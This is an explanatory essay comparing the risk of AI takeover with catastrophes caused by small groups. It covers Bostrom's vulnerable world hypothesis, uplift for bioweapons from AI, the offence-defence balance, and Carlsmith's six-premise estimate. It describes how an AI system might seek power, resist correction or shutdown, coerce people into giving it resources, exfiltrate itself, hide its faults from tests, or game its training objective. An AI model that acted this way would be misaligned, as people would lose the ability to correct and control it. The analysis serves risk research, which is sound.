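# AI Takeover and Empowered Small Groups: Comparing Two Sources of Catastrophic Risk

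## The two dangers and how they are told apart

Research on catastrophic risk covers events that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The field includes asteroids and nuclear war, but much of it focuses on technologies that are still being developed, where two dangers stand out. In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. In a small-group catastrophe, a few people cause a global disaster or the end of humanity, on purpose or by accident, with or without the help of AI. Researchers disagree about which danger is larger, partly because they use the same names for different things.

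Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a small group with apocalyptic intent. The cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and in their twenties and thirties, and some with scientific expertise. Its leaders at first only predicted the end of the world. After a failed bid for political power in 1990, they set out to cause it, with programmes for chemical and biological weapons and a sheep station in Australia where they meant to prospect for uranium. Their attacks killed dozens and affected thousands, but fell far short of ending the world. Nielsen fears that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

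The usual illustrations of AI takeover are thought experiments. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells one that textbooks credit to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. People give a very advanced system the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. More computing power would help, so the system takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers, and humanity loses what it needs to live. Nobody in the story wishes anyone harm, since the operators wanted a proof and the system was working towards one.

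Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, as in Minsky's example. Misuse means that a person does harm with an AI system that follows instructions, as a group like Aum might today.

### Extinction, collapse and mass death

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a definition based on extinction alone as too narrow. Humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction could count, and even then the definition misses outcomes that seem about as bad. A war or pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or an oppressive regime might take permanent control of the whole world. The philosopher Toby Ord gave similar examples in an interview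 with Andy Fitch, describing people reduced forever to foraging, or "a world in chains".

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three end states. In extinction, every human is dead. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it, though people may remain alive and prosperous.

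A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the term has no single crisp definition, and the threshold is a matter of convention. The forecasting tournament described in *The Extinction Tournament* set it at more than 10% of the population dead within five years. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history would qualify, since Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the people then alive, but over decades. The same tournament used "extinction" for a fall in population below 5,000, which is not literally extinction. Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand that also covers disasters with hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. One author's figure for "existential risk" may therefore include events that another author would call global catastrophes.

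This matters because the two dangers may rank differently at different thresholds. In Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), participants at an Oxford conference guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100. Their median answers made the worst engineered pandemic more likely than superintelligent AI to kill a million people or a billion, but less likely to cause extinction. The survey was informal, and it measures the small-group danger only loosely because an engineered pandemic could come from a state as easily as from a cult.

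Still, the reversal makes sense. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some can adapt even to terrible conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, which is much more than showing that the disaster could start. An AI system with lasting control and a reason to remove the last survivors might have a strategy for reaching them, which a pathogen does not.

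The number of deaths can also be a poor measure of whether a catastrophe is existential. A takeover in which nobody died could be an existential catastrophe. An attack that killed a third of humanity would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered over a few generations. Greaves points out that the replacement of humans by other intelligent and sentient beings, including AI, need not be catastrophic from an impartial point of view, since the successors' lives might be as valuable as human ones. Kasirzadeh defines the catastrophe by what happens to humanity, and on that definition the successors' welfare would not make up for human extinction.

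### Who holds the aim and who supplies the means

Aum Shinrikyo and Minsky's mathematician are easy to tell apart, but the cases between them are harder to classify. Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist of the Aum type who wants destruction and relies on a superintelligent system's skill to design a virus and help make and release it. Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with AI help than without it. With enough uplift, a single person would only have to order an AI system to destroy humanity, and the system would do all the planning and work.

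Two questions sort these cases. Who holds the harmful aim, people or an AI system? And does AI supply the means?

| Case | Holder of the harmful aim | Does AI supply the means? | Do people commonly call it AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cult makes and releases a pathogen by itself | People | No | No |
| The same cult does it with AI help | People | In part | Yes |
| A person orders an AI system to destroy humanity | People | Almost entirely | Yes |
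| An AI system acts alone, on an aim nobody gave it | AI system | Yes | Yes |

In a fifth combination, an AI system has the aim and people supply the means. This hardly occurs in a pure form, because the system contributes at least its own planning. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled from earlier work, includes the closest case, in which a misaligned system persuades or coerces people into giving it access to resources or weapons.

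"AI risk" in the broad sense covers three of the four rows, and so does "small-group catastrophe" if the people involved are few. Both labels cover the cult with AI help and the person who gives the order, so anyone comparing the dangers has to decide where to count those two cases. That decision can change which danger looks greater, even among people who agree on all the facts. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of the four cases, from the top of the table to the bottom, were in the proportions 1, 3, 2 and 4. Someone who sorts by whether AI supplied any of the means would find AI the greater danger by nine to one, while someone who sorts by who holds the aim would find small groups the greater danger by six to four.

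Several publications count both dangers as risks from AI. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* distinguishes between catastrophes that follow mainly from human decisions and takeover by a misaligned system, but treats both as existential risks from AI. His examples include terrorists or lone individuals who use AI research to develop superweapons in secret. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, by Katja Grace and her co-authors, presents the possibility that AI could give small groups destructive power as an argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert assessment, lists both malicious use and loss of control as risks from general-purpose AI, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. This grouping is sensible for someone who wants to know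 what could go wrong with AI, but a total that combines the two dangers is little help in judging whether AI systems or small groups are the larger one.

### The counting rule

From here on, this report classifies each case by who or what holds the harmful aim, and notes where a source classifies differently. The first three rows of the table are therefore cases of the small-group danger, and the last is a case of AI takeover. An aim is harmful if pursuing it causes the catastrophe, even if its holder doesn't want anyone to suffer. The aim of Minsky's system counts as harmful by this definition, although it was only to find a proof.

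Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a close precedent. It groups risks by structural features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent", because different groups need different defences. A developer can counter a malicious user by restricting access, guarding the model against theft and monitoring requests, but a misaligned system calls for better oversight and training, plus controls that hold even if the training has failed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks in much the same way, by who bears primary responsibility for the harm. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment by reference to the developer's intent, so a developer who set out to do harm would fit neither definition well. Under the rule used here, that developer counts among the people.

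Reducing one danger can increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI, or making its goals match ours, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to someone who wants to do something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect. If current methods do have it, a single estimate of "AI risk" could stay the same while the risk of takeover fell and the risk of misuse rose.

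Nielsen would object to separating the two dangers. He sees takeover as the best-known instance of a wider problem, the one behind Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Nielsen asks whether nature contains a "recipe for ruin", an inexpensive and easily made technology that could end humanity. If it does, he argues, the power that advanced AI confers matters more than whether people or runaway machines wield it. He may well be right that the dangers have a common cause. Yet his main practical complaint, that alignment work addresses rogue AI while speeding the arrival of dangerous capabilities in human hands, depends on distinguishing the two.

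Some cases are hard to classify. A person who orders an AI system to destroy humanity and a person who asks it for a proof may both set off a catastrophe, but only the first asked for one, so the first case belongs with small groups and the second with takeover. If the person who ordered the destruction changes their mind and the system continues anyway, the aim has become the system's own and the case becomes one of takeover. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Both have harmful aims, but it seems best to count this as takeover if the system ends up in control, since by then the accomplice's wishes no longer matter much.

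Some disasters are accidents. Nielsen recalls that researchers once accidentally engineered a strain of mousepox that could kill even vaccinated mice. A similar accident with a human virus would count as a small-group catastrophe, because a few people would have caused it. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI system burns out a power line through ignorance, which is a mistake rather than a takeover. Other harms have no identifiable culprit. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path on which many lesser AI-induced disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. That may be a serious possibility, but it belongs in this comparison only if AI systems with unintended aims, or a few people, are driving it.

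A third danger is that a few people seize power with the help of AI. Martin puts this in its own category, totalitarianism, in which AI helps a bad value system gain absolute control over most or all of humanity. This report also keeps it separate from the danger of small groups, although the counting rule, applied mechanically, would place it there because people hold the aim. People who want to rule the world need it intact, and they may command a state or a large company, so neither their motives nor their resources resemble Aum's. The report discusses this danger only where it affects the comparison. For example, Martin warns that the surveillance necessary to stop rogue actors could expand until it supports a totalitarian state.

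### A risk run once and a risk run every year

The two dangers may also differ in how they unfold over time. Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risks and step risks, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from passing into a new condition and does not generally grow if the transition takes longer. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

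A one-off risk arises once, during a transition. An annual hazard is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already.

AI takeover is usually treated as a one-off risk. Humanity builds systems more capable than itself, which either remain under human control or do not, and if the transition goes well, most of the danger has passed. The risk from small groups looks more like an annual hazard. Once a sufficiently destructive technology is within reach, there is a chance every year that somebody uses it or has an accident with it. That chance depends on proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more people or organisations, and on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it.

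Which danger is larger therefore depends on the period considered. The risk of an AI takeover may be much larger than the risk from small groups in any single year, yet smaller than the small-group risk over a century, because the yearly chances add up. If defences improve within a decade, the total may stay small. If no civilisation ever reduces the small-group risk, it becomes a candidate for the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to lead to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The order of events also matters, because a takeover could end human attempts at mass destruction, and a bad enough pandemic could stop the development of AI.

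The pairing is only approximate. Each new generation of AI systems might bring its own chance of takeover, which would make takeover look like a recurring hazard. The danger from small groups might last only the few years between the arrival of a weapon and the arrival of a defence. The EA Forum entry associates state risks mainly with nature and step risks with human activity, so treating small groups as a lasting hazard assumes that people will be exposed for many years.

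## Why small groups might gain the power to destroy civilisation

Small groups pose a yearly risk to civilisation only if a few people can get hold of something destructive enough. The argument that a few people eventually will has four steps. Technology makes mass destruction cheaper, the means spread to more people, some of those people want mass death or are careless enough to cause it, and defences come too late. All four must be true, so a good objection to any one would make the danger much smaller. The argument is older than current AI systems, and its early versions were mostly about biology and nanotechnology.

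### From superpowers to individuals

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with three technologies he expected to shape the twenty-first century: genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. The new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put accidents and abuses "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups".

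Joy worried most about self-replication, because an engineered organism or a tiny robot could make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also noted that governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody made money by publicising the dangers.

Joy feared machines as well as terrorists. A conversation in 1998 had persuaded him that intelligent robots might replace humanity. The passage that troubled him most described people drifting into complete dependence on machines, and it turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski was a mathematician, and Joy thought it lucky that he was not a molecular biologist. Joy also considered it quite likely that within twenty years a breakthrough would lead to "assemblers", molecular machines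 that could build almost anything and whose runaway copies might destroy the biosphere. That forecast has failed, as nobody has built an assembler more than 25 years later.

The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar case in his book *Our Final Century* (2003), with more emphasis on biology. In *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014), Rees recalled that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out, but had thought we would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. He argued that it is hard to make a hydrogen bomb in secret, but that millions of people will one day be able to misuse biotechnology, just as they can already misuse computers. Regulations will not stop them all, he thought, because governments cannot enforce such rules worldwide, just as they cannot enforce the drug laws. In a 2006 lecture, reported in Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction* (2006), he said that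 the global village would have its village idiots and that "with this power, just one could be too many". He had in mind people with the mentality of an arsonist or a writer of computer viruses more than religious extremists. He later told Scientific American that error and terror in biology ranked highest on his list of risks for the next 10 to 20 years.

Rees bet money on this view. According to a review of the book in New York Press, he staked $1,000 in 2002 that an instance of "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people by 2020. He then bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 on a weaker claim, quoted in UnHerd, that a single event starting by the end of 2020 would lead to a million casualties within six months. The deadline passed without a settlement because the answer depends on whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Even if Rees won, the result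 would provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

### Bostrom's urn

Joy and Rees had particular technologies in mind. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks more generally whether some invention will destroy any civilisation that makes it. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things.

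Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

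In this imaginary history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret. His colleagues have no reason to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, but explaining it means more people know. If he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics, everyone wonders why the physics departments closed, some of the dismissed researchers work it out, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. The government might then try to confiscate glass and batteries, but both are everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to build more, and the danger returns whenever civilisation recovers. The real world avoided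 this because of a fact of physics that nobody chose.

In these terms, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. It holds that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. They also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Finally, people have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

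Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts for over a decade. This is well short of extinction. He also defines a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but mostly discusses the weaker one. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

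There are four types of vulnerability, and only some of them involve small groups.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration | Small-group danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Yes |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first is safe from retaliation | No, the actors are mainly states |
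| Type-2b | A great many actors each do slight damage because it benefits them | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one | No |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause a disaster through bad luck | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" | Yes, if only a few people are responsible |

Scientists do make the kind of error that Type-0 involves, even if the scenario may look far-fetched. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, they predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8. They had overlooked part of the reaction, and the bomb produced 15 megatons.

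The hypothesis could therefore be true without any danger from small groups, for example if the only black ball in the urn were a weapon that gave states a strong incentive to go to war. AI takeover would also fit Bostrom's scheme, as a Type-0 disaster if developers misjudged the risk, or as something closer to Type-2a if they saw the risk and went ahead because of competition. Type-1 is the most relevant part of the theory for comparing the two dangers.

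A Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive in such a world, so it might not count as vulnerable. If five such people could make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. A weapon that destroys only one city can also devastate civilisation if it is so easy to make that hundreds of people each use one.

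According to the summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like easy nukes, and he warns about the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's own account of nuclear history gives this doubt some support. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, nuclear weapons were still expensive, only nine states had them, and no terrorist group was believed ever to have had one. Bostrom could reply that many other technologies are still to be invented, and that we can't infer the price of an engineered virus from the high price of fissile material.

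### Why harming is easier than helping

Most people never try to kill strangers, and many go out of their way to help them. The philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about the long-term future partly because, he argues, humans sometimes benefit others as an end in itself but rarely harm them as an end. In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept this observation but don't share his optimism. They argue that harming others is easier in practice than benefiting them, which counteracts people's better motives. For the same reason, accidental effects are more likely to be harmful than beneficial, as are the side effects of what people do for themselves and those close to them.

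It is easier to harm people than to help them, and *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015) illustrates this with killing and saving life. A body or a city needs many different parts to keep working, so an attacker has to break only one essential part. The summary argues that as technology increases people's powers, it increases the power to harm until it becomes possible to ruin worthwhile life on Earth forever, whether with weapons or through environmental damage. It also argues that human morality is badly suited to this situation. *Moral Enhancement*, a popular version of the argument in Philosophy Now, traces moral instincts to life in groups of no more than about 150 people. Feeling bad about harming one's neighbours was enough to keep the peace in such groups, but it is a poor safeguard against weapons with global reach.

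This makes the second half of the four-step argument more plausible, but it is not enough to support the argument on its own. Harming has presumably always been easier than helping, yet the world's population has, by Bostrom's estimate, grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years. Good motives, large numbers of helpful people and the police have so far outweighed the advantage of destructive people. Anyone who expects this to change has to explain why. The usual explanation is that until now one person could do only limited damage before others stopped them, but that a self-spreading weapon would remove this limit.

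### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that mass destruction takes both motive and ability. He suggests that the two may be negatively correlated, and thinks this has also protected the world. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people. A disturbed loner may want to, but lacks the skill and patience.

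The exceptions Amodei lists are Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 American anthrax attacks. He regards such people as rare and notes that none of them used a contagious agent. He worries that a capable AI assistant would break the correlation by giving a loner the ability of a virologist without the temperament.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants mass death, which would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and that 80,000 people have the skill to cause it. If motive and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08, so there would probably be none. A negative correlation would make the number smaller still. If an AI assistant gave everyone the skill, all 8,000 would have both, a 100,000-fold increase without anyone becoming more malicious. Real assistants will not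 help everyone equally, and many will refuse, but the example shows how much of today's safety could depend on so few people having both the motive and the skill.

AI Impacts points out that AI could also remove a social obstacle to destruction. Until now, large projects have needed the labour of many people, which particularly hinders projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. Someone who wants to destroy the world has to recruit helpers, any of whom might back out or go to the police. If AI systems can do the work, the project needs hardly anyone's consent. However, this argument does not establish how large the effect is.

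Amodei thinks people should worry about the use of AI to seize power, probably by larger and more established actors, and "likely substantially more so" than about small groups. He is comparing two kinds of misuse, so his judgement does not settle how either compares with takeover by AI systems.

### Whether such a technology exists

All of this assumes that physics and biology allow a cheap weapon of the necessary power, which they may not. Bostrom's glass-and-metal bomb is hypothetical because real atoms do not behave that way, and Joy's assemblers have not been built. Biology is the leading candidate, but natural diseases have rarely caused extinctions. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, a sceptical post on the EA Forum, reports only one confirmed case of a mammal dying out from disease, a species of rat on remote Christmas Island. The post also quotes Toby Ord's argument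 that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for the extinction risk from natural causes to be above 0.1% per century.

A pathogen's designer can combine properties that natural selection would not, but nobody has demonstrated that a pathogen capable of ending civilisation can exist. Amodei also gives a more exotic example, "mirror life", hypothetical organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all known life. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating it, because existing organisms might be unable to break it down, and in the worst case it could crowd out all other life. They thought mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within "one to few decades". Amodei acknowledges substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could create them and what they would do.

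How powerful the weapon must be depends on what counts as a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* offers a guess that an epidemic would begin to threaten civilisation if it killed roughly 10% of humanity, which is at the upper limit of all disasters ever observed. Rees thinks modern societies are much more fragile. He writes that English villages kept going when the Black Death halved their populations, but that modern societies could break down once hospitals overflowed, when only a fraction of one per cent of people had died. Covid-19 was a fair test of that claim, because it killed a fraction of one per cent of the world's population and overwhelmed hospitals in many places. The disruption was enormous, but societies did not collapse. The higher threshold therefore looks more realistic, and if it is right, a weapon would have to be much worse than anything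 in recent experience to threaten civilisation.

### How long skill stays scarce

Joy wrote that knowledge alone would be enough, but laboratory work also requires hands-on technique and the ability to notice when a step has gone wrong. If these skills remain scarce, a weapon can be possible in principle but out of reach for nearly everyone who would want it.

Amodei describes how this objection has changed. In 2023, sceptics said that language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) added nothing to what people could find with a search engine. He replies that search engines never gave people access to much of the practical know-how. Sceptics then argued that models could supply theory but could not help a person through the whole process. He answers that an assistant can work with someone interactively over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help someone fix a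 computer. He adds that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it comes without a starting point. If an untrained person's chance of success were one in ten thousand, tripling it would make it only three in ten thousand. The measurements also come from a company with a commercial interest in how people see its models, though it is unclear which way that would bias a warning about their dangers. Amodei's argument relies more on the trend than on the present level. He expects skill to stop being a barrier if models keep improving. He thought they were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide a science or engineering graduate with no specialist training in biology through the whole process.

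Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle, which governments could make harder to overcome. When Amodei wrote, the US federal government did not require companies that make genetic material to screen their orders. He supports such a requirement, but as a complement to safeguards on AI models.

The shortage of skill might limit the danger only for a time. Bostrom expects that for several years, only people with specialised training and equipment could misuse some black-ball technologies. Screening the staff of a few laboratories would reduce the risk considerably during those years. Later, as the methods became simpler, the technology would spread to people whom nobody had screened. The delay would still be valuable if people used it to build defences.

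### Whether defence keeps up

Any technology that helps attackers may also help defenders. AI Impacts raises this objection to its own argument, saying that if AI speeds up intellectual work in general, it should also speed up work on reducing risks. Vaccines, disease monitoring and protective equipment could all improve along with the means of attack. Whether the risk grows depends on how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides become more capable.

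In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. They found in both cases that growing investment by the two sides favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough. A simplified version of the cyberattack case shows why. If a program has a fixed number of security flaws, attackers and defenders might each find any given flaw with probability *x*, searching independently. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found and repaired it, so the share of flaws open to attack is *x*(1 − *x*). As better tools raise *x* for both sides, this share rises from 9% when each finds 10% of the flaws to 25% when each finds half, then falls back to 9% when each finds 90%.

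The result depends on whether defenders can repair what they find. A software company can send one correction to every customer, although customers who do not install it remain exposed, whereas a correction in biology has to reach billions of people. Amodei calls this an asymmetry between attack and defence, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations extremely quickly to prevent much of the damage. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, which are much less likely to kill people on the same scale, and thinks that with enough investment defence might keep pace with them.

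The objection therefore works better against some weapons than against others. General optimism about defence is hard to justify, and so is the assumption that attackers will keep their advantage forever. Amodei thinks future technology could shift the balance in biology towards defence. Bostrom describes a period of danger that begins when a destructive technology is discovered and ends when protection becomes affordable. If no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable. Even a ten-year gap between weapon and defence could be fatal if the annual hazard were high.

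### How many people would do it

People commit violence mostly for reasons such as money, power, revenge or a political cause, and a global plague serves few of these. Rees argues that extremist groups with definite political aims are unlikely to release a pathogen because they cannot predict the results. His "worst nightmare" is instead an environmental fanatic who thinks the planet has a few billion people too many.

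Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that violent individuals might not want to carry out biological attacks, even if AI systems made them feasible. The attacker could well be infected, the weapon is hard to aim at particular people, and it does not suit the military fantasies that many killers have. The process also takes months, which may require more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei replies that motives can change, that organised terrorists have shown plenty of patience, and that even if the motive is very rare, one person who has it is enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over a few years.

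Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter from destroying civilisation. He offers no count to support this, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. Ordinary means of killing dozens of strangers are already widely available, but very few people use them, which suggests that the residual is small or that most of its members never act. However, Bostrom argues that once everyone has heard of an attack, it becomes an obvious option for others. Vision's *Our Fragile Future* quotes Rees on why even a small number of people with destructive inclinations should worry us. If each of them can do more damage, the danger grows even if their share of the population does not.

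Bostrom also argues that uncertainty about the residual matters less than one might expect. Take his figure of one in a million, or 8,000 people. Suppose a new weapon might require anywhere from one attacker to thousands to end civilisation, with every factor of ten in this range equally likely. Halving the residual to 4,000 then prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which has about an 8% chance. Bostrom gives a similar estimate, a 5% or 10% reduction in risk. This reasoning assumes that a single attacker might be enough and that everyone in the residual would act and succeed. If most would give up or fail, the number of effective attackers could be close to one or zero, and halving it would reduce the risk much more.

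Motives also limit how bad the catastrophe is likely to be. Easy nukes could devastate civilisation even if nobody wanted to end the world, because hundreds of people who each wanted to destroy one city would be enough. Extinction is harder to bring about this way. Rees's fanatic wants to reduce the population, not eliminate it, and a terrorist who wants to punish a nation usually wants their own side to survive. Extinction would require either one of the few people who want everybody dead to get a weapon capable of it, or someone with a smaller aim to release a weapon that spread much further than intended. Accidents require no murderous motive, and Persson and Savulescu give a reason to expect accidents to do more harm than good. But an accident can release only what somebody has already made, and hardly anyone has a reason to make something that could kill every human being.

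## Why AI systems themselves might be the larger danger

A takeover by AI systems would not require anyone to want a catastrophe. According to the usual argument, companies trying to build useful products could create a system whose aims conflict with what people want, which would give the system reasons to take control. Few people are murderous, and most of those lack the skill to do much harm, but if the argument is right, neither fact protects against an AI takeover.

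### From useful goals to a bid for power

Companies have good commercial reasons to build AI systems that pursue goals. An assistant that plans and books a whole trip saves more work than one that only lists flights. A system can have goals in this sense without having feelings. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the strongest recent statement of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They describe this as "wanting" to win, and they think that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things.

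An AI system's goals may not be the ones its developers intended. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the takeover argument but accepts that training goes wrong in small ways. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests.

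Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and a system cannot finish its task if people switch it off. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, including power. A system with an unintended goal would therefore have some reason to resist correction, even if the goal sounded harmless.

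An AI system would also have to be capable of taking over. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

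| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
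| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least confident about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but developers might need only one that behaved well in the situations it actually met. He also expected ordinary tests to reveal many faults before release, unless systems actively hid them. On the fifth, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of the defeat of humanity. People might take effective action at that point, although he thought a world that had let things go so far would be in serious trouble.

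The result is the product of the premises' probabilities, so it changes in proportion to each one. Someone who is certain that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 would replace 65% with 100% and get 7.9%. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles the result to about 10%, and lowering it to 10% gives 1.3%. Being certain of the last premise would add only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain the early failures.

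Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. Rohin Shah used his own numbers in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he later thought should be closer to 4%. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought 5% was far too low, because it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

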